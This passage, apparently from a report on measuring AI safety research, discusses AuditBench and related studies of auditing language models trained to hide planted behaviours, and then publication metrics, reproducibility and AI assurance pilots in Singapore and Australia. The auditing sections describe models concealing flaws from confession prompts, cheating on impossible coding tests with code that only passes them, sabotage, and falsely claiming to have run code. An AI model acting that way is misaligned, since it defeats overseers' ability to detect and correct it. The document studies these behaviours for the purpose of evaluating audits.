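| Chat and the best tool | 58.0% |
| Chat and the second- and third-best tools | 53.2% and 51.6% |
| Chat and simpler versions of those three tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that steers the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

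In the three best tools, a second AI model writes many varied prompts and collects the target's responses. The simpler versions offer the same techniques but leave the agent to think of the prompts, and they were no better than chat alone.

The 35.5% for chat alone may seem high for models trained to hide something. In the online discussion of AuditBench, a reader who had asked about this relayed the team's explanation that some behaviours are hard to hide and that ten guesses make success fairly easy. Wrong guesses also carry no penalty, and all 56 models have a planted flaw. The score therefore measures how often an auditor finds an existing flaw, but not how often it would report a flaw in a model that has none.

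A separate test at Anthropic did include benign models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two benign ones. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment. Two benign models are also far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, since an auditor who wrongly accused half of all benign models would still clear both one time in four.

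AuditBench addresses some of the caveats in the original proposal, since it is open and has 56 models instead of one. But it only partly solves the problem of tuning on the test set. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 models for developing their tools, but included them in the published results. One of the two case studies they use to show a tool making a difference also comes from those 12. A later project could easily report results for the other 44 models separately.

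### The tool-to-agent gap

Before running expensive audits, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool on its own in two ways. In one test, they put the tool's output into a single prompt and asked an AI model for ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In the other, a judge who already knew the behaviour decided whether individual outputs contained strong evidence of it. Some tools did well on such tests but failed to help the agent running the audits, which the team called the tool-to-agent gap. The transcripts suggest three causes.

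In two-thirds of the runs that offered one of the simpler tools, the agent never used it. The version with a second model reliably exposed some behaviours that agents with the simpler version found in only about 15% of runs.

A tool could also distract the agent from better ideas. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of these runs, the agent used its questions to pursue suspicions taken from the summaries, such as a desire for self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. Steering towards honesty reduced success more because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have. On one of the easier groups of models, the summaries lowered success by 5 percentage points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

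Agents sometimes failed to reach the right conclusion even with good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. A tool that reads the model's internal activity picked up features related to competitive programming, but agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more and more excitable during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

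In a standalone test, a judge who knows the answer only has to recognise evidence for it, whereas an auditor has to come up with the explanation. Standalone scores can therefore show that a tool produces relevant information, but not that it helps auditors find more flaws, and they might find fewer with it. Standalone tests are still sensible during development, when a team may want to try twenty settings in an afternoon. To claim progress, the team should also run the same auditor with and without the tool, for the same length of time.

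The gap depends on the auditor as well as the tool. A more capable agent might use the simpler tools properly and ignore false leads, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may narrow the gap. Results from Haiku 4.5 may therefore not show how much a stronger agent or an experienced person would gain from the tools. Anyone citing a tool's score should name the agent that used it and rerun the chat-only baseline whenever the agent changes.

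### What an average hides

Averaged over all the configurations, agents found the behaviour in 51.3% of audits of models that had learned it from documents and had the milder concealment training, but in only 22.2% of audits of models that had learned it from demonstrations and had the stronger concealment training. In this harder group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

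The best tool's 58.0% combines two very different results. It found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits of the two groups trained on documents, an average of 84.6%. Since all four groups are the same size, its average on the two groups trained on demonstrations must be about 31.4%. If a fraction *w* of the testbed consists of models trained on documents, the tool's expected score is

84.6*w* + 31.4(1 − *w*).

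At *w* = 0.5, this gives the published 58.0%. The same tool would score 71.3% on a testbed with three-quarters of its models trained on documents, and 44.7% on one with a quarter. The even split in AuditBench is a design choice, and nobody knows which group future systems will resemble more.

The results also varied by behaviour in ways the overall figures don't show. Agents given Petri's summaries did slightly worse on average than agents with chat alone, but they caught the model that gives in to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, against 17 for chat alone. They did much worse on the model that withholds information to protect animals, catching it in 37 runs against 60. An auditor with enough time would probably want to use both methods.

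For some models, the results look much as Roger predicted. One of them opposes AI regulation when specific laws come up. Chat alone exposed this behavior in one run out of 16, while three different tools each did so in 14 or 15. In an average across 56 models, a jump that large adds only a percentage point or two. Teams should publish results for each model and each training method alongside the average, as Sheshadri and colleagues did.

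The breakdown can also influence what researchers work on. Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity beat chat alone on the easiest group, by 46.9% to 40.2%, but did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than chat alone on models with the stronger concealment training. That training targeted only prompts that elicit confessions. In the discussion of AuditBench, one reader took the result as meaningful evidence against a broad class of interpretability methods for auditing. Another replied that it counted mainly against the methods available now, since researchers had explored little of what might be possible.

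### How others have used AuditBench

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used AuditBench much as Marks had hoped. They trained a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned, gave the add-on to the standard agent, and reported a success rate of 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that works on a model's internal activity. Readers could compare the method with a dozen others without having to interpret a custom-built test.

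The comparison also shows that a bug in training data can make a shared score unreliable. Sheshadri and colleagues later found one in the data for the stronger concealment training. On average, 11.2% of the training pairs contained a user's message where the model's reply should have been, so the affected models sometimes went on to write the user's next message. A scan found this in 20.3% of sampled transcripts. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and reran every experiment.

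On the corrected models, chat alone scored 35.5%, compared with about 37% in an earlier summary by Sheshadri and colleagues, and the best tool scored 58.0%. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, not 58.0%, which suggests that they used the earlier version. If their method still scored 59% on the corrected models, its lead would shrink from six points to one.

Other researchers have taken the models and applied measures of their own:

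- *WaXup* (2026) tests another way of getting models to describe themselves, on smaller AuditBench models built from Qwen3 14B. Its score is the share of answers to 50 questions that correctly identify the behaviour.
- *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) covers 14 of the models and "students" trained from them. An auditor with no list of candidates at least partly identified the behaviour from three answers in 38% of cases for the original models and 78% for the students.
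- *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reuses the training recipe to make new models with four of the behaviours.
- Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested their method on seven of the Qwen models, chosen because they clearly showed their stated behaviour.

These uses are good evidence that AuditBench is valuable to people outside the team, though they do not produce a single score that rises from paper to paper. They also expose weaknesses that the standard score misses. In the distillation study, one prompt forbade the model from denying that it had a goal. With that prompt, the auditor rarely recognised when a model had no planted behaviour. A method with that weakness could still score very well on a testbed where every model has a planted behaviour.

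### Planted and natural flaws

A tool that finds planted flaws may do so by picking up traces of the planting. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested for this by training the same behaviour into small models in different ways. They made 61 models covering three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the quirks from the models' internal activity.

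How easy a quirk was to detect depended heavily on how the team had trained it into the model. Quirks were usually among the hardest to detect when the team mixed them into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise. The team also trained new models on the flawed models' answers. One detection technique identified the quirk in these new models 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. The ranking of training methods changed from quirk to quirk and between the two base models, so a team cannot correct its scores with a single factor.

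The strongest results in the study generally came from comparing the flawed model with a clean reference model, which auditors of a real system often don't have. The models were also very small, with about a billion parameters, and their quirks were benign, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger systems.

Planting a flaw can also make it harder to detect. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training a flaw into a model often damages its general conversation and makes its reasoning look unnatural. Across 19 models from the *Lottery* study, one technique for reading internal activity worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Scores on planted flaws could therefore be too high or too low, depending on the tool and the training. Sheshadri and colleagues checked three of their corrected models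 for such damage and found that they kept 95.4% of the original's performance at following instructions, but sometimes invented facts or wandered off topic.

A natural flaw may also have been part of the model from early on, and a tool might then treat it as normal. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench behaviours. Their add-on described the behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when they were planted after the add-on was trained, but in only 8% and 10% when the model already had them before that training. Both behaviours were still planted, so the test only partly imitates the natural case.

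Kane and colleagues offer more direct evidence. Their method gives a model examples of a suspected behaviour but lets it adjust only a small part of itself. A model that already has the tendency should learn the behaviour more easily. They calculate

R = (score after adjusting a fraction *p* of the trainable parameters) / (score after adjusting all of them).

The method separated planted flaws from controls, then did the same for two flaws that nobody had planted: Google's Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent distress in long conversations, and Qwen3.6 35B sometimes claims to have run code it had not run. With 5% of the trainable parameters, R was 0.64 for Qwen's false claims about code. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier large search had provoked.

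This shows that success on planted flaws can carry over to natural ones, at least for one method and two flaws. However, other researchers had already discovered both flaws, and an auditor must suspect a behaviour before using the method to test for it. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

None of these studies shows whether the tools that lead on AuditBench would also lead on real systems. To find out, researchers would need to run the same tools on planted and natural flaws and compare the rankings. The appendix to *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* suggests using models that companies have already released as a source of natural flaws, with the problems found in use as the answer key. One example is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering its users. The key would be incomplete, because users may have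 missed some flaws. An agent's training data could also include reports of the famous flaws, so the best test cases would be flaws discovered after its training ended.

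## Publications as milestones

A funder who asks a project to "publish its results" by a certain date could mean that the team should post a paper online, get it accepted by a conference or journal, have other researchers cite it, or have someone outside the team reproduce the finding. The team has almost complete control over posting, but acceptance depends on reviewers and citation depends on other researchers. Reproduction depends both on outside researchers and on whether the finding is true.

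### Posting a paper

AI researchers usually post their papers on arXiv, a free server for preprints, which are papers that no journal or conference has yet reviewed. A preprint has a public date and a fixed text that outsiders can criticise, so it shows that the team finished a piece of work. A preprint is weak evidence of quality, because arXiv's moderators screen for basic standards and do not check results.

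AI has also made preprints much easier to produce. Submissions to arXiv have doubled in two years, and Gault (2026) reported in October that arXiv was limiting how many papers each author can submit because its moderators could not keep up. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of AI's role in science, cites early measurements in which detected use of generative AI was associated with 36–60% more preprints. Part of that gap may exist because prolific authors adopted the tools sooner.

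Rules meant to keep out poor papers can also delay good ones. arXiv no longer accepts unreviewed survey papers in computer science, on the grounds that language models write so many of them. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) found that machine-written text was more common in surveys, but that machine-written papers of other kinds outnumbered machine-written surveys by almost six to one. The rule could remove half of the papers in the Computers and Society category. A governance project that promised to post a survey on arXiv by June could finish it on time and still miss the milestone.

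### Acceptance and the count of safety papers

Acceptance adds the judgement of several reviewers and is easy to count. In 2026 researchers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three main machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). The model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers (4.2%) under AI safety.

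| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The share grew about 25-fold from a tiny base. If the model missed just five safety papers in 2019, the true growth was about 16-fold. The count also depends on where the line is drawn between safety and the neighbouring classes. The researchers published their instructions and the model's reasoning for every paper, so anyone who prefers a different boundary can redo the count.

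The count leaves out workshop papers, rejected papers, preprints, company reports and forum posts, where much safety work appears. Google DeepMind's team announced in a blog post that it was turning away from sparse autoencoders, and Marks proposed the auditing score on a forum. The model classified 657 papers as interpretability but only nine as control, the study of how to use an AI system safely without trusting it, and five as model organisms. It could give each paper only one topic, so it probably put some work on model organisms in other categories. Even so, a funder who judged these areas by acceptances would conclude that almost nobody works on them.

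Safety funders don't account for most of the growth either. The researchers searched the full texts for links to a list of safety organisations and funders, and found them in five of the nine safety papers from 2019 but only 150 of the 954 they could retrieve from 2026. They estimate that the search missed roughly 10% of affiliations, which is far too few to explain the fall in the share of papers with links.

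Acceptance also depends on timing. A team that misses a conference deadline or has its paper rejected may wait months for another chance at a suitable venue. Journals such as *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) accept papers all year round (NeurIPS, 2026), but TMLR is now introducing quotas. A solo author can submit two papers a year, or four if they also review for the journal. Most people could not fulfil a grant that required three solo papers there in one year.

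A milestone that accepts any peer-reviewed venue is easy to game. Pirelli (2026), in *Opening Pandora's box*, collected more than 4,000 paper titles and topics from social media ads selling authorship, and matched them to 2,062 papers in the proceedings of 366 conferences published by IEEE, a large engineering society. At one conference, the matched papers made up 23.5% of all papers.

### AI-written papers

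NeurIPS (2026) ran an AI-text detector called Pangram on submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Authors could use AI only for light editing. Pangram splits a paper into passages of about 250 to 350 words and reports the percentage that it flags as AI-generated. The chairs rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) without review and asked for evidence that people had done the substantial work on another 123.

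The benchmarks and datasets track matters more to projects that test AI systems. In samples of 996 submissions from each year, the share with at least 90% of passages flagged rose from 0.8% in 2025 to 9.3% in 2026, and the share with at least half flagged rose from 5.6% to 43.7%.

These figures describe writing style, which is not a reliable sign of how careful the research was. A careful researcher may let a model write up a sound experiment. The figures also depend on the detector's settings. When the chairs used passages of about 100 words for the position papers, the share with at least 90% flagged fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The rise between years, measured with the same settings, is more informative than the level in either year.

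Reviewers still seem to filter out many of the weaker papers. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, a regular event at these conferences, received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. Single authors wrote 9% of them in 2024 and 24% in 2026. More than 90% of the workshop's spotlight papers had less than a quarter of their text flagged, while rejected papers had the most flagged text. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) found a similar pattern at NeurIPS and ICLR, where detector scores rose faster among papers that were not accepted.

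But reviewers use AI as well. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) cites an estimate that 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI. At the interpretability workshop, 24 heavily AI-generated papers received both a human review and an AI-generated one, and the AI-generated reviews rated them 1.38 points higher on average. If this holds elsewhere, AI reviewing weakens peer review most for heavily AI-generated papers, which most need filtering. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) describes a fully autonomous AI system whose paper scored above the average acceptance threshold at an ICLR workshop.

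Even rejected AI-written papers can distort the number of accepted papers. Suppose a conference accepts 250 of 1,000 submissions, or 25%. The next year it receives the same 1,000 plus 400 worthless ones, and again accepts 25%, which is now 350 papers. If reviewers reject all the worthless ones, the acceptance rate for the original 1,000 rises to 35%, although their quality hasn't changed. Because the three main conferences have kept their acceptance rates between 20% and 30%, the number of accepted papers partly reflects how many were submitted. The share of safety papers is less affected, unless AI-written submissions are more common in safety than in other fields.

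The meaning of "accepted" can also change. In 2026 the interpretability workshop had room for about 200 posters, so it accepted other papers as virtual posters if they met its standard. A milestone should specify the kind of acceptance that counts.

### What citations measure

Citations show that other researchers noticed a paper, but they accumulate slowly, and a citation may be a criticism or a passing mention in a list of related work. People can also trade or buy citations, and Pirelli found signs of citation manipulation among the papers whose authorship was for sale.

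*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined which factors are associated with citations in AI safety. The team looked for every benchmark paper on jailbreaks, hallucination (confident false statements by a model) or prompt injection (instructions an attacker plants in text that a model will read). They found 31 dated between 30 November 2022 and 1 November 2024. The conference count treats hallucination as a truthfulness issue rather than a safety issue, so the two studies cover somewhat different fields.

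Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run each benchmark's example scripts on a powerful server. They followed the written instructions, gave up after four hours of setup and debugging, and recorded the better of their two results. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Result | Papers | Share of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran without changes | 12 | 39% |
| Ran after changes | 9 | 29% |
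| Did not run | 3 | 10% |
| No code available | 7 | 23% |

Chu and colleagues write that 61% of the repositories need changes before they run, but that figure includes the seven papers without code. Of the 24 with code, half ran unchanged. The 16% with flawless installation guides are five papers, about one in five of those with code. These results are still poor, given that the testers were experienced and the scoring was generous. The share of benchmarks that ran did not improve significantly over the two years, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest improvement.

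Most faults were small, such as mismatched library versions or file paths that existed only on the author's computer, but even small faults can make results hard to compare. For example, OpenAI changed the interface of its Python library in version 1.0, which broke some benchmarks that did not specify a version. One tester rewrote the calls to the library, while the other wrapped or patched the library to accept the old calls. Both got the code running, but with different, undocumented changes to the test.

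The citation analysis used citation density, the number of citations per day since release, excluding self-citations. Citation density correlated most strongly with the h-index of the paper's most prominent author, with a rank correlation of 0.71. An h-index of 40 means that 40 of a researcher's papers have at least 40 citations each. The author's h-index therefore accounts for about half of the variance in citation ranks (0.71² ≈ 0.50). Well-known authors may attract attention regardless of quality, or they may do better work, and the data are consistent with both explanations. GitHub stars per day correlated less strongly with citation density, at 0.47.

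Benchmarks with runnable code had significantly more citations per day than those with no accessible code (p = 0.004). Benchmarks whose code ran without changes were also cited significantly more than those with no accessible code (p = 0.005), while those whose code needed changes did not differ significantly from either group. The study supports releasing working code, but does not show that repairing an existing repository would bring more citations. The p-values measure the strength of the evidence against chance, not the size of the advantage.

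Scores for code quality, including one from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors and poor style, had no significant correlation with citations. With about 27 repositories, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.38 to pass the usual significance test, and correcting for many comparisons raises that threshold, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The sample also predates today's coding agents, which can tidy code with little effort, so a high Pylint score is probably even weaker evidence of a team's care now.

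A citation target is easier for some teams to meet than for others. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI papers from five leading companies and six American universities, giving each institution credit in proportion to its share of the authors. The totals work out to about 78 citations per paper for the companies and 22 for the universities. Most of these figures come from OpenAlex, a database that omits papers companies publish only on their own websites. It held none from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues had to collect those separately. A citation target should name the database used, because a widely read report may not appear in it.

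### Whether the finding holds up

A reproduction is the most informative of the four events, but people use the word for several kinds of check. Rerunning the authors' code on their data can expose a misreported number, but it will repeat any bug in the code. Rebuilding the method from the paper's text may reveal such a bug. Changing the conditions tests how far the finding extends. Szablewski and colleagues did this by training the same quirks into models in different ways.

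Papers now give outsiders much more to work with. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to read 56,800 papers from five AI conferences. Among empirical papers, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%, but they did not rerun any experiments. They took success rates from an earlier study, 86% for papers with open code and data and 33% for papers with open data only, and weighted them by how common each type was. For 2024, when 91% of papers used open data, the calculation is approximately

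0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64.

The 86% comes from six successes in seven attempts. A 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 49% to 97%, so the estimate for the whole field is very uncertain. The method also assumes that the same rates applied at every conference throughout the decade.

Direct tests give a much wider range of results. In *PaperDoctor* (2026), an AI system drew up 167 plans to reproduce results from papers that ICML had selected as orals or spotlights. It ran 132 of them, but only 19 produced the reported number. Plans for papers written by AI agents mostly failed earlier. Only 18 of 86 ran, and 13 of those produced the reported number. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), an agent reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 claims from 20 papers, including studies of cancer. About 60% of its failures came from problems with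 the data, and 11% came from the agent's own errors.

An agent's failure to replicate a result is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof that the paper is wrong. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) makes the same point about its own agent, which failed to replicate several results that the researchers had good reason to trust. A successful replication is more informative, provided the agent did not copy the number from the paper.

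Published results in other sciences often fail to hold up when experiments are repeated. *Reproducibility* (2025) recounts an eight-year attempt to repeat 193 experiments from prominent cancer papers. The team completed 50, and the effects were on average 85% smaller than the originals. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, large replication projects reproduced 36% of the results they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics.

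### Reporting practice in alignment research

Alignment papers seldom come with an independent check. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, reports a pilot in which one person coded ten papers for five practices:

| Practice | Papers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive discussion of limits or remaining risk | 90% | 60–98% |
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 40% | 17–69% |
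| Transparency and disclosure | 10% | 2–40% |
| Complete reporting | 10% | 2–40% |
| Independent verification | 0% | 0–28% |

Ten papers are too few for precise estimates, and because only one person coded them, there is no measure of agreement between coders. Navaie calls the figures indicative and is coding a sample of at least 30 papers with a second coder.

The zero also partly reflects how verification was scored. A paper earned credit only if it cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. New findings are rarely replicated before the paper about them appears. A fairer measure would check what had happened to each claim two years later.

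Navaie also scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on a set of principles. Navaie describes independent verification as near zero in every group, but the published group scores are 0 for red-teaming papers, 0.75 for papers on learning from human preferences, and 1 for the single papers on interpretability and robustness. The average across the eight papers is about 0.6, which suggests partial efforts such as releasing material that others could use to check the results. Structured accounting for uncertainty scored 0 in every group, even though almost every paper in the pilot discussed its limitations.

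### The case for publications

Papers still have several advantages that other common measures lack. Submitting a paper invites criticism from people with no obligation to the team. Reviewers miss many errors, but the evidence from the interpretability workshop suggests that they can still tell strong work from weak. A team that expects review may also run a missing comparison before anyone asks for it.

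A paper leaves a lasting record of what the team claimed and how it reached the claim, whereas software repositories change often and a blog post can disappear when a company redesigns its website. A later group can use that record to find a mistake, as Wang and colleagues did with R-Judge's scoring rule. Benchmark papers are also fairly open. Chu and colleagues found public repositories for 87% of them, compared with 44% of other papers on the same topics.

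Universities assess researchers largely by papers and citations, so a project that offers no publications may struggle to recruit a doctoral student, however useful its software. *Opportunities in Open Science, Metascience, and Artificial Intelligence* (Aiken, Tananbaum and colleagues, 2025) reports calls at a workshop of researchers and funders for incentives beyond publication metrics. Until employers also look beyond these metrics, a funder who ignores papers puts junior staff at a disadvantage when they apply for jobs.

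### What a sound publication milestone requires

A publication milestone is much more valuable if it includes code that people outside the project can run. The team should specify the Python version and the exact version of every important library, and provide a small example that finishes quickly. The code meets this standard if an outsider can get the example working on a clean machine using only the written instructions.

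Asking authors to fill in a form is a weaker requirement. After NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, the share of its papers that described their hardware began rising by 11.7 percentage points a year, compared with 0.8 points a year before. Coakley and colleagues found that the share with open code kept rising at about the same pace, roughly five points a year. Other things changed over the same period, but the pattern is what one would expect if authors readily supply details that take little effort to report.

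The paper must also state a claim that someone could test and find false, such as "The tool raises the success rate of a named agent by at least ten points on these 44 models." A statement like "We present a new auditing tool" is not enough, because it is true as soon as the tool exists. The team should write the claim down before running the final experiment, and keep a fixed copy of the code and data that produced the result.

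Finally, someone independent has to check the claim. Navaie would accept a replication by a separate team or a structured attempt by outsiders to break the result, and suggests that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for these checks. Choosing the claims by lottery would stop teams from offering only their safest ones. The funder should also choose the checker, since a team facing a deadline has an incentive to ask a friend.

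The milestone should count as reached once the checker publishes a result, whether or not it agrees with the paper. Otherwise the team loses money if an honest check contradicts the paper, even though a sound negative result may be what the field needs. The funder can use the result to decide separately whether to keep funding the method.

Checking whether a stranger can run a project's code can take about one working day. Chu and colleagues spent a little over 220 hours on 27 repositories, including two independent attempts at each. Repeating an expensive training run would take far longer.

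## Pilot deployments and adoption

A pilot deployment is better evidence that a project is useful than an outsider getting its code to run. The outsider shows that the code works but may have no need for it, while an organisation hosting a pilot has a real system to test and a reason to want the result.

People also use the word "pilot" for weaker kinds of trial. When Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, it published a "pilot demonstration" covering 14 models and 111 scenarios. Anthropic chose the scenarios and ran the tests itself, so this was a demonstration, not a pilot deployment. Demonstrations can be informative, but the makers of a tool naturally choose examples that suit it. In a report described in *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance*, the testing firm Resaro and Partnership on AI warn buyers that product demonstrations do not reliably predict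 how an AI system will perform in real conditions. Resaro sells independent testing, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

A proof of concept checks whether a method can work at all, often on a prototype that nobody relies on. Adoption usually comes after a pilot, when people outside the project keep using the tool without the project's staff leading the effort. A successful pilot may not lead to adoption, and a tool can spread without a formal pilot.

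### A working definition from Singapore

The AI Verify Foundation is a nonprofit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). In February 2025 the two bodies launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with specialist testing firms. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives five ground rules:

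1. The application uses at least one large language model or multimodal model.
2. The application is live or meant to go live, so proofs of concept do not qualify.
3. The exercise consists of technical testing, not a check of whether staff followed a process.
4. The testers examine the whole application, not just the model inside it.
5. The tester is external, meaning a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application.

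The requirements for a live application and an external tester would suit almost any pilot. The other rules set the scope of this pilot, and a project with a different scope, such as testing image classifiers, could replace them.

The list has two gaps as a definition for open projects. It counts a team that runs its own new tool on a bank's chatbot as external, even though the team has a stake in how well the tool appears to work. Ten of the testers in Singapore used their own proprietary platforms. The list also does not require anyone to act on the result, so a company could complete a pilot without reading the test report.

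### What happened in the Singapore pilot

AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers 17 deployers and 16 testing firms. About half of these organisations were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other jurisdictions. The applications included an airport's chatbot, a coding assistant and a bank's tool for drafting emails to wealthy clients. Sixteen of the 17 applications were live, though seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users.

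Each pair decided which risks mattered most, how to measure them, what inputs to use and how to score the outputs. Many pairs spent a total of 50–100 hours over two to four weeks. The most common difficulty, reported in 13 of the 17 cases, was finding or creating realistic test data. Standard benchmarks were suitable for general risks such as offensive content, but rarely for other risks, because they contain no questions about a particular bank's products or a hospital's rules. Most pairs used both human reviewers and AI judges to score the outputs. The organisers recommended checking AI judges against human experts and testing an application's intermediate steps as well as its final output.

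AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) shows why intermediate steps are worth measuring. Changi General Hospital had built an application that summarises colonoscopy and tissue sample reports and recommends follow-up based on a clinical guideline. The hospital wanted to deploy it widely without having someone check every summary. The consulting firm SoftServe tested the application on about 100 anonymised reports for which medical experts had supplied the right answers. SoftServe checked separately whether the application extracted eight key facts, such as the number of polyps, and whether its recommendation was correct. SoftServe also turned the guideline into a computer program to see which recommendation the facts implied.

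The application sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong, because several criteria can lead to the same advice. Testing only the final advice would have missed those errors. The hospital planned to do without routine checks, but the exercise, which took about 30 hours of staff time, led to the conclusion that a medical expert has to stay involved. The accuracy results are confidential, and the case study does not report what the hospital decided.

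Most testers in the pilot used only a few hundred test cases. If an application fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, and the failures are independent, the chance that *n* cases will expose at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A test of 300 cases has a 95% chance of catching at least one failure if the failure rate is 1%, but only a 26% chance if the rate is 0.1%. Even a perfect score on the hospital's 100 reports would have been compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. In a guest article in the main report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI estimates that it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence. By the same calculation as above, it takes about 92,000 prompts, and 10,000 would give only a 63% chance of catching the failure.

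### Which outcomes could have failed?

The organisers aimed to inform future testing standards, lay the foundations for a viable assurance market, and inform plans for software used in testing, including the Foundation's own Moonshot platform.

Once the pairs had finished their tests, the pilot was almost certain to provide "inputs" for standards and software, because any reasonable report would count as an input. The organisers defined the market outcome as greater awareness of external assurance and a foundation for possible accreditation, and holding and publicising the pilot would achieve most of that. A viable market needs paying customers, so a harder target would have been the number of deployers who bought another test within a year.

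The organisers also chose not to see the test results. This probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals, but it meant the organisers could not report how many serious faults the testers found or how many deployers fixed something. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* instead promotes the pilot by its activity, citing more than 100 participants, 33 companies and hundreds of hours.

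The organisers could have learned more without seeing any confidential results by asking every deployer afterwards whether the tests had led it to change the application, then publishing only the total. A total of 11 out of 17, for example, would have revealed little about any one company. If only 1 out of 17 had made changes, that would have been a useful warning that the tests rarely had an effect.

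Later events are better evidence because the pilot did not guarantee them. In January 2026 IMDA published version 1.0 of its voluntary testing guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*. The guidelines draw on the pilot and on comments from more than 60 companies, although IMDA already had a draft ready for consultation when the pilot ended.

On 18 May 2026 Singapore also announced a scheme to accredit testing firms. Pilot participants had asked for one, according to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, though testing firms have an interest in accreditation that helps them win customers. The scheme is expected to open in the third quarter of 2026, according to the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. Accreditation will be free and last for 12 months, after which firms must apply again.

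The organisers turned the pilot into a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications. This total appears to include the original 17, since AI Verify Foundation lists 13 in the latest cohort. Three of the original deployers returned in that cohort: Changi General Hospital, the technology company NCS and the software firm Fourtitude. Their decision to repeat external testing is stronger evidence of demand than the number of participants. All three used a different testing firm the second time, so this is evidence of demand for external testing in general rather than for a particular firm's methods. Other deployers may have continued testing privately.

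The programme's entry rules make repeat use harder to observe. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* requires each application to add to the organisers' knowledge, for example by covering an untested industry or type of risk. This rule suits a programme meant to learn about many kinds of AI, but it might exclude a bank that wants to retest the same chatbot every six months. The programme's totals would then omit that routine testing, even though it is a clear case of adoption.

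### The Australian pilot

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency piloted its draft "AI assurance framework" from September to November 2024. The framework is in practice a questionnaire that helps public servants identify and manage the risks of a proposed use of AI. Staff from 21 government agencies volunteered to try it. The first three of its 11 sections cover the purpose, expected benefits and main risks. If officials rate every risk as low, they can stop there with an executive's approval. Otherwise they complete the other eight sections.

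The Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations* reports these survey results:

| Question | Share of respondents or responses |
|---|---|
| Did the tool identify risks that existing processes would have missed? | Close to two-thirds said yes |
| Was the guidance helpful? | Close to 90% found it helpful or very helpful |
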